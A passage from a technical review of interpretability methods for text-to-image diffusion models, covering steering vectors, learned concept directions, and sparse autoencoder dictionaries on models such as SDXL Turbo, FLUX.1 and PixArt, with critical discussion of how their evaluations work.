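*CASteer* scales each layer's vector to the same length, which discards information about where the concept makes the largest difference. Ohib, Hahn and Malek (2026), in *Concept Spaces in the Residual Stream of Diffusion Transformers*, keep that information. They computed mean differences from 35 prompt pairs in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with separate cross-attention layers. (Despite the title, the vectors come from the cross-attention outputs just before these join the residual stream.) At each denoising step, they divided the differences at all layers by one shared number:

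v_ℓ = d_ℓ / √(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + … + ‖d_L‖²)

where d_ℓ is the mean difference at layer ℓ and L is the number of layers. With two layers whose differences have lengths 3 and 4, the steering vectors have lengths 0.6 and 0.8. One α then pushes harder where the concept makes a bigger difference, and the team found that this varied substantially between layers. A large difference doesn't prove that a layer matters more, though, since its activations may simply be larger overall.

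The team also computed a separate vector for each denoising step, because a model may represent the same concept differently at different noise levels. The SDXL-Turbo result suggests that separate vectors aren't always necessary. *ELROND* (2026), which finds directions from gradients instead of prompt pairs, uses only the noisiest step in large models because the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps.

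Steering in PixArt-α increased emotions and styles smoothly, and as measured by CLIP, it often did at least as well as asking for the concept in the prompt. A "surprise" direction computed only from pictures of people also worked on a cat, so it wasn't specific to human faces. Subtracting a direction worked less well than adding it, which the team suggests is because the prompt keeps reinforcing the concept. *CASteer* may have had more success with subtraction because it subtracts most where the concept is strongest, instead of applying the same −αv to every patch.

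As an alternative to the mean difference, Ohib and colleagues pooled the activations from both sides of the pairs and took the direction along which they varied most. This also gave usable directions, and combining the top two worked better than using the first alone. They took this as a hint that some concepts need more than one direction. But the pooled activations also vary with the scenes in the prompts, so the first direction may have partly represented differences between scenes, and the second may have represented some of the concept.

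MM-DiTs have no separate cross-attention outputs, so *SHIFT* (2026) records the text tokens after each block for prompt pairs such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". It computes a separate difference for each token position and another for the single vector that summarises the whole prompt.

### Learning a direction instead

Concept Sliders (Gandikota et al., 2024) use training instead of averaging. For each concept, they train a small change to the model's weights, which in turn changes the activations. A layer's weight matrix W becomes W + αBA, where B and A are narrow matrices with few numbers to train. In the simplest case, B is a single column b and A a single row a, and the layer's output for an input x changes by α(a·x)b. This resembles steering along b, except that the size of the change depends on the input. SliderSpace (2025) starts from a prompt instead of a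 named concept. It finds the main ways the model's pictures for that prompt vary and trains a slider for each.

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) learns a vector that is added to either the text encoding or the U-Net bottleneck, without changing the model's weights. It pairs pictures that contain the desired concepts with a prompt that doesn't fully describe them, and adjusts the vector to supply what the prompt leaves out. Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. According to Ekin and Gandelsman, this combined method finds directions for individual words in CLIP's text vectors, then corrects them using the diffusion model's noise predictions.

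Learned directions can be better controls because training selects them for their effect on the picture. For the same reason, their success is weaker evidence about how the model works. Training may find a direction that produces smiles even though no ordinary prompt moves activations that way. A mean difference is computed from activations that ordinary prompts produce, so if adding it makes faces smile, it is more likely than a learned direction to resemble something the model uses.

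### Text embeddings as an alternative

Ekin and Gandelsman question whether control requires internal directions. They use a language model to write 100 pairs of prompts, then average the difference between the text encoder's outputs for the two prompts in each pair. They add the resulting vector to the words in the user's prompt that a language model picks.

On FLUX.1-dev, they had a vision-language model score whether the picture showed the requested edit, and measured how much each method raised that score. Their method raised it by 0.38, compared with 0.36 for Concept Sliders, 0.18 for SAEdit and 0.15 for FluxSpace, Dalva and colleagues' method for editing attention outputs. SAEdit and FluxSpace stayed closer to the original pictures, but largely because they often failed to change the style or setting.

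The choice of tokens to steer mattered about as much as the choice of method. Steering only the first token raised the score by 0.15, while steering every token raised it by 0.44 but changed the rest of the picture much more.

This is a good reason for someone who wants a slider to try a text direction first. It doesn't show that text directions are better than internal mean differences, because none of the competing methods adds such a difference. FluxSpace computes a new edit for every image, SAEdit also works on text vectors, and Concept Sliders change the weights.

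In a U-Net with ordinary cross-attention, moving all the text vectors by the same amount is a special case of steering the cross-attention outputs. Adding αd to every text vector shifts all the keys in a layer equally. For any image patch, the matching scores then all change by the same amount, so the attention weights stay the same. The values also shift equally, and so does their weighted average. This adds α·Md to the output at every patch, where M is a fixed matrix for that layer, so the same vector d sets the direction at every layer. Moving only some of the text vectors also changes the attention weights, and has more effect on patches that attend to those words.

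Internal steering can also use a different direction at each layer and step, and adjust the push to what each patch contains. This seems most useful for removing concepts. SAFREE, which works mainly on the text, removed less of Snoopy than *CASteer* did and lowered Mickey's score more. When the task was to remove the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, GPT-4o still recognised it in 40% of SAFREE's pictures and 5% of *CASteer*'s. But SAFREE doesn't use mean differences, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from where the two methods steer.

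Internal directions also reveal more about the generator, since the same text direction can steer any generator that shares the text encoder.

Contrasting prompts can still fall short when the difference is computed inside the generator. Ekin and Gandelsman's image model drew five fingers whether the prompt asked for five or six. The activations from those two prompts may differ, but neither prompt produced a six-fingered picture. Some studies instead use contrast pairs made of edited images, which can supply the missing example.

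## Getting directions without labels: sparse autoencoders

We can only use contrast pairs to find concepts that someone has thought to name. An image generator may represent things that nobody would think to list, such as the left edge of the main object. An unlisted concept can also get mixed into the direction for a listed one, as glasses did with smiling. It would help to list all the directions a layer uses first and name them afterwards.

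Principal components are one such list, but a layer has no more of them than it has dimensions. They also lie at right angles to each other, so overlapping features such as age and glasses can't both be on the list. The network's neurons are another candidate. A neuron is one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer, and it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. That vector gives each neuron a direction. However, a 2022 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread reported that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match a single clean feature. The usual alternative is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

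### Encoding and decoding

An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a list s, with one number for each entry, or feature, in the dictionary. Its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of h:

s = ReLU(W·(h − b) + c)

ĥ = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + s_m·d_m + b

Here W is a matrix, b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, usually scaled to length 1, and s_i is the feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present. To steer with feature i, a researcher adds αd_i, as with a mean difference.

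Take the earlier activation h = (3, 1) in a model that represents age along (0.6, 0.8) and glasses along (1, 0). Suppose an SAE has learned these two directions and a third one for hats, and both offsets are zero.

| Feature | Row of W | Row times h | After ReLU | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 1) |
| Glasses | (1, −0.75) | 2.25 | 2.25 | (1, 0) | (2.25, 0) |
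| Hat | (−0.8, −0.6) | −3 | 0 | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (3, 1), so the reconstruction is exact. The dot product of h with the age direction was 2.6, but the SAE's age activation is only 1.25. The other 1.35 came from the glasses, whose direction overlaps with age by 0.6 (0.6·2.25 = 1.35). The encoder's row for age is at right angles to the glasses direction, so glasses no longer raise the age value.

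Many other sets of directions could also reproduce (3, 1). To choose between them, SAEs rely on the assumption that only a few concepts are present at any one position, so that a dictionary of real concepts needs few entries at a time. The classic training loss, averaged over many activations, is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most feature activations to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the penalty also favors smaller activations even when the same features stay active. With λ = 0.8 and the directions above, the loss is lowest when the activations are 1 for age and 2 for glasses, instead of 1.25 and 2.25, so the reconstruction, (2.6, 0.8), is too weak.

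TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations. With k = 1, only the glasses feature would remain in the example. A fixed k gives a patch of empty sky as many features as a crowded street, so BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of features over a batch of activations. JumpReLU SAEs leave feature activations above a threshold unchanged and set those below it to zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting features as nearly on-off. In the example, a threshold of 1 keeps both 1.25 and 2.25, but a threshold of 1.5 removes the age feature.

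An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Alexis D., 2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features, some of which systematically occurred together. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the features. The cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest learned direction was typically only 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Nobody knows the true features in an image generator, so researchers have to test a dictionary by checking what its features respond to and what they change.

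### Dictionaries for SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, whose U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. They switched these blocks off one at a time and picked the four with the largest effect on the picture. Then they ran 1.5 million captions through the model in its one-step mode and recorded what each of these four blocks added to the residual stream at each of 16 × 16 positions. This gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best dictionaries had 5,120 features per block, four times the number of dimensions in each vector, with 160 active at each position.

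The blocks seem to do different jobs:

| Block | What changes when it is off | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Size, orientation and framing of objects | Composition |
| mid.0 | Little, and hard to describe | Unclear |
| up.0.0 | Local details, with the composition mostly intact | Details |
| up.0.1 | Most colours and textures | Style |

The features mostly fit these roles. With a prompt for a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, the most active features in down.2.1 included one for strings of lights and another for the suit. Those in up.0.1 controlled things like shadows and fur colour. Activating up.0.1 features alone with an empty prompt produced pictures of textures. Features in up.0.0 often worked only in a suitable context.

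The team also measured which blocks' features mattered most in RIEBench, their image-editing benchmark. Features in up.0.1 mattered most for edits to colour, material, background and style, and those in up.0.0 for the other edits. Surprisingly, features in down.2.1 hardly mattered. This may be because the benchmark uses pairs of similar prompts with the same starting noise, so the two images already share a composition.

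Subtracting six times the strings-of-lights feature's own contribution removed the lights, which shows that the direction is effective. The result is weaker evidence that the model depends on the feature to draw lights, because the intervention reversed the feature much more strongly than *CASteer* does with β = 2.

The SAEs were trained only on one-step generation, but they also explained most of the variation in the activations at every step of four-step SDXL Turbo and of the original SDXL, which runs for 20 steps or more. After the early steps, the set of active features changed little from step to step. *CASteer*'s vectors similarly transferred from SDXL Turbo to SDXL.

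Guidance did affect steering. When the team added a "tiger texture" feature in both the run with the prompt and the run without it, the texture didn't appear, even at twice the strength that worked in other setups. Adding the feature only in the run with the prompt worked, and the best results came from also subtracting it in the run without the prompt. This fits the guidance formula, in which these two options multiply the feature's effect by about 1 + w and 1 + 2w, compared with adding it in both runs, where w is the guidance weight.

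Training SAEs on large diffusion transformers required an extra step, rescaling the activations. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the image tokens of FLUX.1-schnell, mainly at layer 18 (counting from zero), the last double-stream block. At first, over 99% of the features never became active. A few dozen directions contained most of the variation in the residual stream, so an SAE could explain over 60% of the variation while using almost none of its dictionary. The team then rescaled the activations before training so that they varied equally in every direction, and undid the rescaling afterwards. This reduced the share of inactive features to below 30%.

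Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to score the features of a dictionary with 64,000 entries and k = 64. Gemini described each feature from the images that activated it most, then judged whether other images matched the description. SAE features generally scored better than neurons. So did features from ITDA, a kind of dictionary that takes less compute to build and uses actual activations from the data as its entries. But the automatic score doesn't capture a difference the team found by inspecting the features. ITDA's tended to represent colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's represented objects such as hats and faces.

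The features could steer FLUX.1, within limits. An "anime" feature restyled the picture for the prompt "A cartoon", but it couldn't turn a photograph into a cartoon for a prompt like "A person". Subtracting a feature removed only small details, and steering at all seven denoising steps instead of the first five caused visible artefacts. The team suggests that late layers have little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related. If so, looking at the images that activate a feature can lead people to overestimate what it can change.

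Surkov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary of 12,288 features for the same layer and had more success in a few examples. They added each feature's direction to the outputs of layer 18 and every later layer. Features learned on schnell also steered FLUX.1-dev, so at least some directions exist in both models.

### Dictionaries for the text encoder

*SAEdit* applies an SAE to the final output of the T5 text encoder. To find a direction for laughing, it encodes every token of "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and takes each feature's highest activation in each prompt. It then divides the feature's value in the second prompt by its value in the first. A feature that goes from 0.1 to 2 gets a ratio of 20, while one that goes from 3 to 3.1 gets about 1. The method keeps the second prompt's values for features whose ratio is above a chosen fraction of the largest ratio, and sets all other features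 to zero. It repeats this for many prompt pairs written by a language model and takes the main direction that the results have in common.

The ratio can overrate features that were completely inactive in the first prompt. A tiny accidental activation can give such a feature an enormous ratio, which may push the real laughing feature below the cut-off. Using many pairs should reduce this problem, because accidental activations differ from pair to pair.

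To edit a picture, *SAEdit* adds the direction to the feature activations of one token, such as "woman", and decodes the result. Because the decoder is linear, this is equivalent to replacing the token's text vector with its reconstruction and adding a fixed vector. *SAEdit* therefore steers with an ordinary text direction, which the dictionary makes cleaner. In the paper's examples, plain differences between T5 vectors either edited too little or changed other parts of the scene, and the SAE directions avoided both problems. The edit's strength grows exponentially over the denoising steps, up to a limit, so that the layout can form before the edit has much effect. The same directions worked in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, since both use T5.

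Like other text directions, those found by training SAEs on text encoders reveal little about the generator itself. Shabalin and colleagues make this point about Kim and Ghadiyaram's *Concept Steerers* (2025), which also trains SAEs on text encoders.

### Features that change during denoising

Diffusion models pose a problem for SAEs that language models don't. The same layer processes almost pure noise at the first step and an almost finished picture at the last, so the average and spread of its activations change from step to step. A single encoder has to work for all these steps.

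*TIDE* makes the encoder depend on the denoising step. Before encoding, it transforms each activation:

h_mod = h·(1 + scale) + shift

where scale and shift depend on the step and start from the values in the model's own adaptive normalisation. The team trained a separate TopK SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, with up to 73,728 features. When they replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction, PixArt-α predicted noise about as well as before.

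The step-dependent part contributed little to this. On new images, it lowered the average squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity from 0.962 to 0.964. Training on a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens raised the similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962, even without the step-dependent part. Together with the transfer in SDXL, these results suggest that shifting statistics are a fairly mild problem if the goal is only to reconstruct activations.

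Most of an activation carries over from one denoising step to the next, so a feature can look active at step 40 only because the model introduced it at step 5. This makes it hard to tell when a feature enters the picture. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) remove what carries over. For each image position, they record the activation at six points during denoising. They fit a linear model that predicts each activation from the one before it, and keep only the residual, the part the prediction misses. They then join the first activation and the five residuals into one long vector, and train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these vectors.

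Suppose one number in the activation goes 8, 4, 7, 3.5, and the linear model predicts that it halves at each step. The SAE's input is the first value followed by the residuals, (8, 0, 5, 0). The 5 shows that something new entered at the third point. In the original sequence, a feature for that event would also have to account for part of the final 3.5.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the linear model alone explained about two-thirds of the variation after the first recorded point. The team trained a dictionary of 3,840 features on one cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net. For 64% of the features, at least three-fifths of the effect fell on a single transition between recorded points, compared with 4% of features in an SAE trained on the original sequences. However, this method reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 47% of the variation instead of 58%.

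To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt at one of four steps during generation, such as from a cat to a tiger, then tried to infer the step from the five features that changed most. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary version, which is no better than guessing. In a diffusion transformer, DiT-XL/2, they changed the class label at one of three steps and compared their method with an SAE similar to *TIDE*. A classifier given five features found the right step 62% of the time with their method and 54% with the *TIDE*-like SAE. This advantage disappeared when they removed information about the size of the change, which is larger for early switches.

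Because the researchers chose the moment of the switch, these tests are good evidence that the features record when something changed, but they don't establish what the features mean. Steering with these features worked about as well as steering with other dictionaries, so their main benefit is a better account of when changes happen.

### Naming the concepts first

An SAE's features come without names, and there may be no single feature for the concept someone wants. Supervised methods start with the names.

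*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary L1-penalized SAE, trained on the U-Net bottleneck of small models for faces, animals and churches. It then freezes the SAE and trains a matrix M for each concept. M maps the feature activations s to an edit of the bottleneck, Δh = Ms plus an offset. Training uses CLIP to make the edited picture match a concept such as "smiling", much as Kwon and colleagues did. To test the result, the team keeps only the features with the largest weights in M and varies their strength.

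They used classifiers to measure the change in the intended attribute and the average change in other attributes, then divided the first by the second. For smiling, the ratio was 4.5, compared with 3.2 for Kwon and colleagues' method and 3.4 for the best competitor. For a big nose, it was 1.06, compared with 1.04 for Concept Sliders. The ratios varied widely between pictures (about ±2.3 for smiling), so only the smiling result looks like a clear improvement.

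He and colleagues present the edit as a causal test of whether the features represent the concept. But the edit uses the columns of M, which were selected in training because they produce smiles, rather than the SAE's decoder directions. A successful edit therefore shows that the selected features are useful for deciding how to change the bottleneck, but not whether adding the features' own decoder directions would produce a smile.

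In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) fixed the whole dictionary of concepts in advance. They built roughly 1,500 prompts from a list of hair and eye colours, poses, objects and places, and encoded them with the T5 encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each concept gets a block of ten trainable numbers, which are set to zero for every prompt that doesn't mention the concept. Training then adjusts these numbers and a decoder so that the decoder reproduces T5's text vectors from them.

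The ten numbers are the same in every prompt that mentions the concept, so each concept always adds the same vector after decoding. The method therefore amounts to fitting one vector per concept by least squares. It can still be useful. Replacing brown hair with blond worked in all of the more than 50 pictures the team inspected, including pictures of combinations that were missing from the training prompts, though the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture.

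A method that starts from a list of named concepts can't discover any others. It also shares a problem with contrast pairs, which is that a concept's vector can pick up other concepts that often appear with it. If most prompts with blond hair mention sunshine and "sunshine" isn't on the list, the vector for blond hair will partly represent sunshine. An unsupervised SAE has spare entries that could represent sunshine separately.

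### Are dictionaries needed at all?

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire released in October 2026, disputes the main reason for using SAEs, which is the belief that individual neurons mix too many unrelated concepts to be useful. Researchers thought this mixing happened because networks run out of room. Cammarata argues that the standard examples came from flaws in an old image classifier, InceptionV1, and from weak tools. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. A neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts often began with one and expanded to others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

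Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. In follow-up work on another language model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22% as the models grew, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

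Some dictionary features also appear to duplicate single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a feed-forward layer, in language models. In late layers, a substantial fraction of the active features closely matched single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs, so they are less likely to correspond to something definite in the model.

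Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the best reason to keep using dictionaries. They show mathematically that if activations are sums of a few basic features, a small SAE should find the most common ones and a larger SAE should find those plus rarer ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

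They also found that a broad feature can disappear as the dictionary grows, replaced by several narrow ones, and then return at still larger sizes. For example, a feature for words starting with "a" gave way to features for "ab" and "ap" before coming back. The effect went away when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features, so it may come from setting k too low.

Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but at this threshold, the part of one direction perpendicular to the other is about as large as the part along it. Steering with the two could therefore have noticeably different side effects. Directions that are stable between sizes may also differ between training runs of the same size. Lim and Dasari (2026) found such differences in TopK SAEs for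 language models in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were the most likely to reappear.

None of these studies examined an image generator. InceptionV1 classifies images in a single pass and does not generate them or remove noise. Peng and colleagues gave their two models only text. These results are a reason to repeat the tests on generators, but they are weak evidence of how those tests would turn out.

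Direct comparisons in generators so far favour SAE features over neurons. In FLUX.1, SAE features were generally easier to describe, although a few neurons got extremely high scores. In SDXL Turbo, SAE features transferred visual properties between pictures more effectively than neurons for eight of nine kinds of edit. Copying over the difference between the two pictures' activations was also highly effective, so the main advantage of SAE features is finer control.

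These comparisons may underrate neurons because they predate recent tools for interpreting neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open-weight language models by both what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. These neurons steered about as well as trained methods. Shabalin and colleagues judged FLUX.1's neurons only by the images that activated them. Choosing them by their effect on the picture as well would be a fairer test and wouldn't require training a dictionary.

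## Choosing the feature that controls a given concept

An SAE feature that is consistently active on red dresses may still fail to turn a grey dress red when its decoder direction is added. Activation shows when the feature is present, but its effect on the image depends on the decoder direction and on how later layers respond to it. SAE training doesn't test this effect because it evaluates the reconstruction of the model's activations rather than the finished image.

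### Detecting and producing

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two roles separately in the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They applied the model's final word-prediction step to each feature's decoder direction to score every token in the vocabulary, and used the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the feature's label. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this label. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral text "In my experience,", amplified the feature, and measured how far the highest-ranked token from the label rose in the model's predictions.

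A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and made the model write coherent sentences about hair. Few features scored high on both. Features that detect a concept were mostly in the first half of the network, and features that produce one were mostly in the last third.

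Dropping features with low output scores raised the average steering score on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. In the larger model, the average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. (The paper's claim of a nearly threefold gain uses an earlier study's lower scores as its baseline.) But AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so the filter raises the average by leaving out concepts whose feature steers badly. A user can apply it to identify a feature that won't work, but not to find a better one.

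*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same split in vision models. The researchers trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP's image encoder. Their interpretability score measures how closely a feature's activations follow CLIP's ratings of how well each picture matches a concept name. To measure steerability, they set the feature to a high value while the encoder processed a blank white image, asked the vision-language model LLaVA what the image showed, and compared its answer with the concept name. Only 18.8% of features scored above average on both measures. For UnCLIP, which generates new pictures from the CLIP encoding of an existing one, the share was 11.9%.

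These shares depend on the thresholds the team chose. When they counted a feature as steerable if it beat the average neuron of the original encoder, the 18.8% share rose to 29.1%. Comparing the shares with chance is more informative. In the LLaVA experiment, 38.7% of features were above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability. If the two were unrelated, 17.0% of features would be above average on both, which is close to the actual 18.8%. For UnCLIP, the share expected by chance is 14.4%, slightly more than the actual figure. So a feature with a clear meaning was about as likely to steer well as any other.

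### Descriptions and paired pictures

One common way to find a feature is to search written descriptions, like those Gemini produced for Shabalin and colleagues. This requires thousands of descriptions per dictionary, and they describe what each feature detects, which can differ from what steering with it does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Michael A., 2026), the top examples of some features in two language models were disclaimers about being an AI, but steering with these features brought out a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in the other.

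Another way to describe a feature is to activate it and observe the effect. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision encoder an empty image, activated one feature and prompted the attached language model to describe the image. Combining this method with top-activating images gave the best descriptions. For an image generator, the equivalent would be describing pictures made with and without the feature, which requires at least one extra picture per feature.

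A second approach compares two pictures. For RIEBench, Surkov and colleagues use matched pairs, such as a pig and a bunny. A segmentation model outlines the animal in each picture. The team averages each feature's activation inside the outline, divides by the total for all features, and subtracts:

score of feature i = (its share in the bunny) − (its share in the pig)

Suppose the bunny's activations are 5 for fur, 4 for long ears and 1 for big eyes, and the pig's are 1 for fur, 8 for snout and 1 for big eyes. Fur and long ears each score 0.4, snout scores −0.8, and big eyes score 0 because their activation is the same for both animals. To make the pig more like a bunny, the method adds fur and long ears and subtracts the snout.

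After the team discarded pairs with missing objects or bad outlines, RIEBench had 20 to 47 pairs for each of nine kinds of edit. Deleting objects was the hardest, and the object often moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing. The more features the method transfers at once, the closer it gets to copying the whole difference between the activations, so success with 160 features is weak evidence about any one of them. The method also needs a picture that already shows the desired result, and anyone who has one could steer with the plain activation difference instead.

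*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses separate pictures of 20 kinds of object instead of matched pairs. To find the features for horses, for example, it ranks SDXL Turbo's features by how much larger their share of the activation is on horses than on other objects. It then looks for the smallest set of top-ranked features that lets a linear classifier separate horse patches from the background almost as well as the full dictionary does. This method selects features that detect horses, so Baker also tested whether the same features could remove horses from some pictures and add them to others.

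The results depended on the steering strength as well as on the features. With strengths tuned by generating pictures, ESSI was best at adding objects and the older method SAeUron was best at removing them. After removal, a classifier no longer recognised the object in 94% of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 83% of ESSI's. With strengths set separately for each task using a linear probe, SAeUron came first in both. The test of adding objects is also weak, because it measures how much the classifier's score for the object changes compared with its scores for other objects, but ignores whether the score goes up or down. A feature that made a picture look less like a horse could therefore do well on the test of adding horses.

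Ranking features by how strongly they are associated with a concept has a similar weakness in language models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the top-ranked features weren't the best for steering.

### Searching by example patches

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, need neither written descriptions nor a picture of the desired result. The user types "red dress", and the method compares these words directly with the image patches that activate each feature:

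1. Generate 10,000 pictures and record where in each picture every feature is most active.
2. For each feature, take the 64 pictures with the highest activations and cut out a small patch around the most active spot. Leave out features that are active in fewer than 64 pictures.
3. Turn the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, represents pictures and text in the same space.
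4. Average each feature's 64 vectors, giving more weight to patches with higher activations, and scale the result to length 1. This is the feature's centroid.
5. Turn the query into a vector with SigLIP 2 and pick the feature whose centroid has the largest dot product with it.

A feature for dresses of any colour may match the query "red dress" better than a feature for red does. Xu and colleagues therefore also try a contrastive query, which subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and scales the result to length 1.

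For example, suppose SigLIP 2 represents "dress" as (1, 0) and "red dress" as (0.8, 0.6), and the dictionary has a dress feature with centroid (1, 0) and a red feature with centroid (0, 1). The direct query scores 0.8 for the dress feature and 0.6 for the red feature, so the method wrongly selects the dress feature. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives the contrastive query (−0.2, 0.6), or about (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling. This query scores 0.95 for the red feature and −0.32 for the dress feature, so the method selects the red feature. If the original prompt asked for a green dress, the method subtracts "green dress" instead.

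To steer, the team outlines the dress in the original picture with a segmentation model. They then generate the picture again from the same prompt and noise, and change the activations inside the outline at every denoising step:

h′ = h + ρRu

Here u is the chosen feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and R is the typical length of an activation at that layer and step. The strength ρ is therefore relative to R, and α in the earlier notation equals ρR.

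### An audit of 150 dictionaries

The search can only find features that are active on at least 64 patches. To see how many features qualify, Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They covered five layers, three types of SAE (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) and five ways of preparing the activations or initialising the SAE.

One TopK dictionary at an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variation in the activations, but only about 280 of its 18,432 features (1.5%) had been active in the last 256,000 training tokens. Shabalin and colleagues also had a problem with inactive features in their first FLUX.1 dictionaries.

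Initializing the SAE's offset to the average activation increased the share of features in use in every comparison. In the middle layer, where the team steered, it gave L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries roughly two to four times as many searchable features and usually improved steering. TopK dictionaries already had over 12,000 searchable features, and adding more didn't reliably improve steering. On Nitro, an L1 dictionary with 1,583 searchable features steered better than a TopK dictionary with 18,189.

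### How well the chosen features steer

The steering benchmark has 1,000 cases, made from 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The cases include turning a green dress red, a wooden chair into a metal one, straight hair curly and a closed umbrella open. In half the cases, the prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in the other half it specifies something that conflicts with the target.

For comparison, the team built a dense direction for each case. They generated a second picture from a prompt for the target, then subtracted the average activation inside the outline in the original picture from the average in the second. The table shows how much each method raised the SigLIP 2 similarity between the outlined region and the query, multiplied by 1,000. SANA, the multi-step model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled, reuses SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

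| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct query, average of 15 dictionaries | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Contrastive query, average of 15 dictionaries | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Contrastive query, best dictionary | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |

With the best dictionary, a single feature achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the dense direction's gain. The averages over all dictionaries, 79%, 69% and 82%, are fairer estimates, because the team identified the best dictionary from the same cases. The dense direction is also a modest baseline, since it comes from one pair of pictures instead of an average over many, and on Nitro it did much worse than rewriting the prompt.

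The scoring also favours the retrieved features, because SigLIP 2 both chooses the feature and scores the picture. If it associates "wooden table" with rustic kitchens, the search may pick a rustic-kitchen feature, and the resulting picture will score well even if the table hasn't turned to wood. The dense direction doesn't have this advantage, because SigLIP 2 doesn't choose it. A different scoring model or human ratings would address this bias, but the benchmark uses neither.

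The team also used SigLIP 2 to choose the steering strength, trying ten values of ρ for every case and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of ten produces a gain even when the direction is useless. If ten pictures differed from the original only by independent random changes in score, the best of them would on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the original. The real effect is probably smaller because pictures made at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, but the benchmark did not include randomly chosen features, so its size is unknown. One result suggests that the effect matters, because a Nitro dictionary with only 373 searchable features still achieved 56% of the dense direction's gain, though it is very unlikely to have had a separate feature for each of the 100 concepts.

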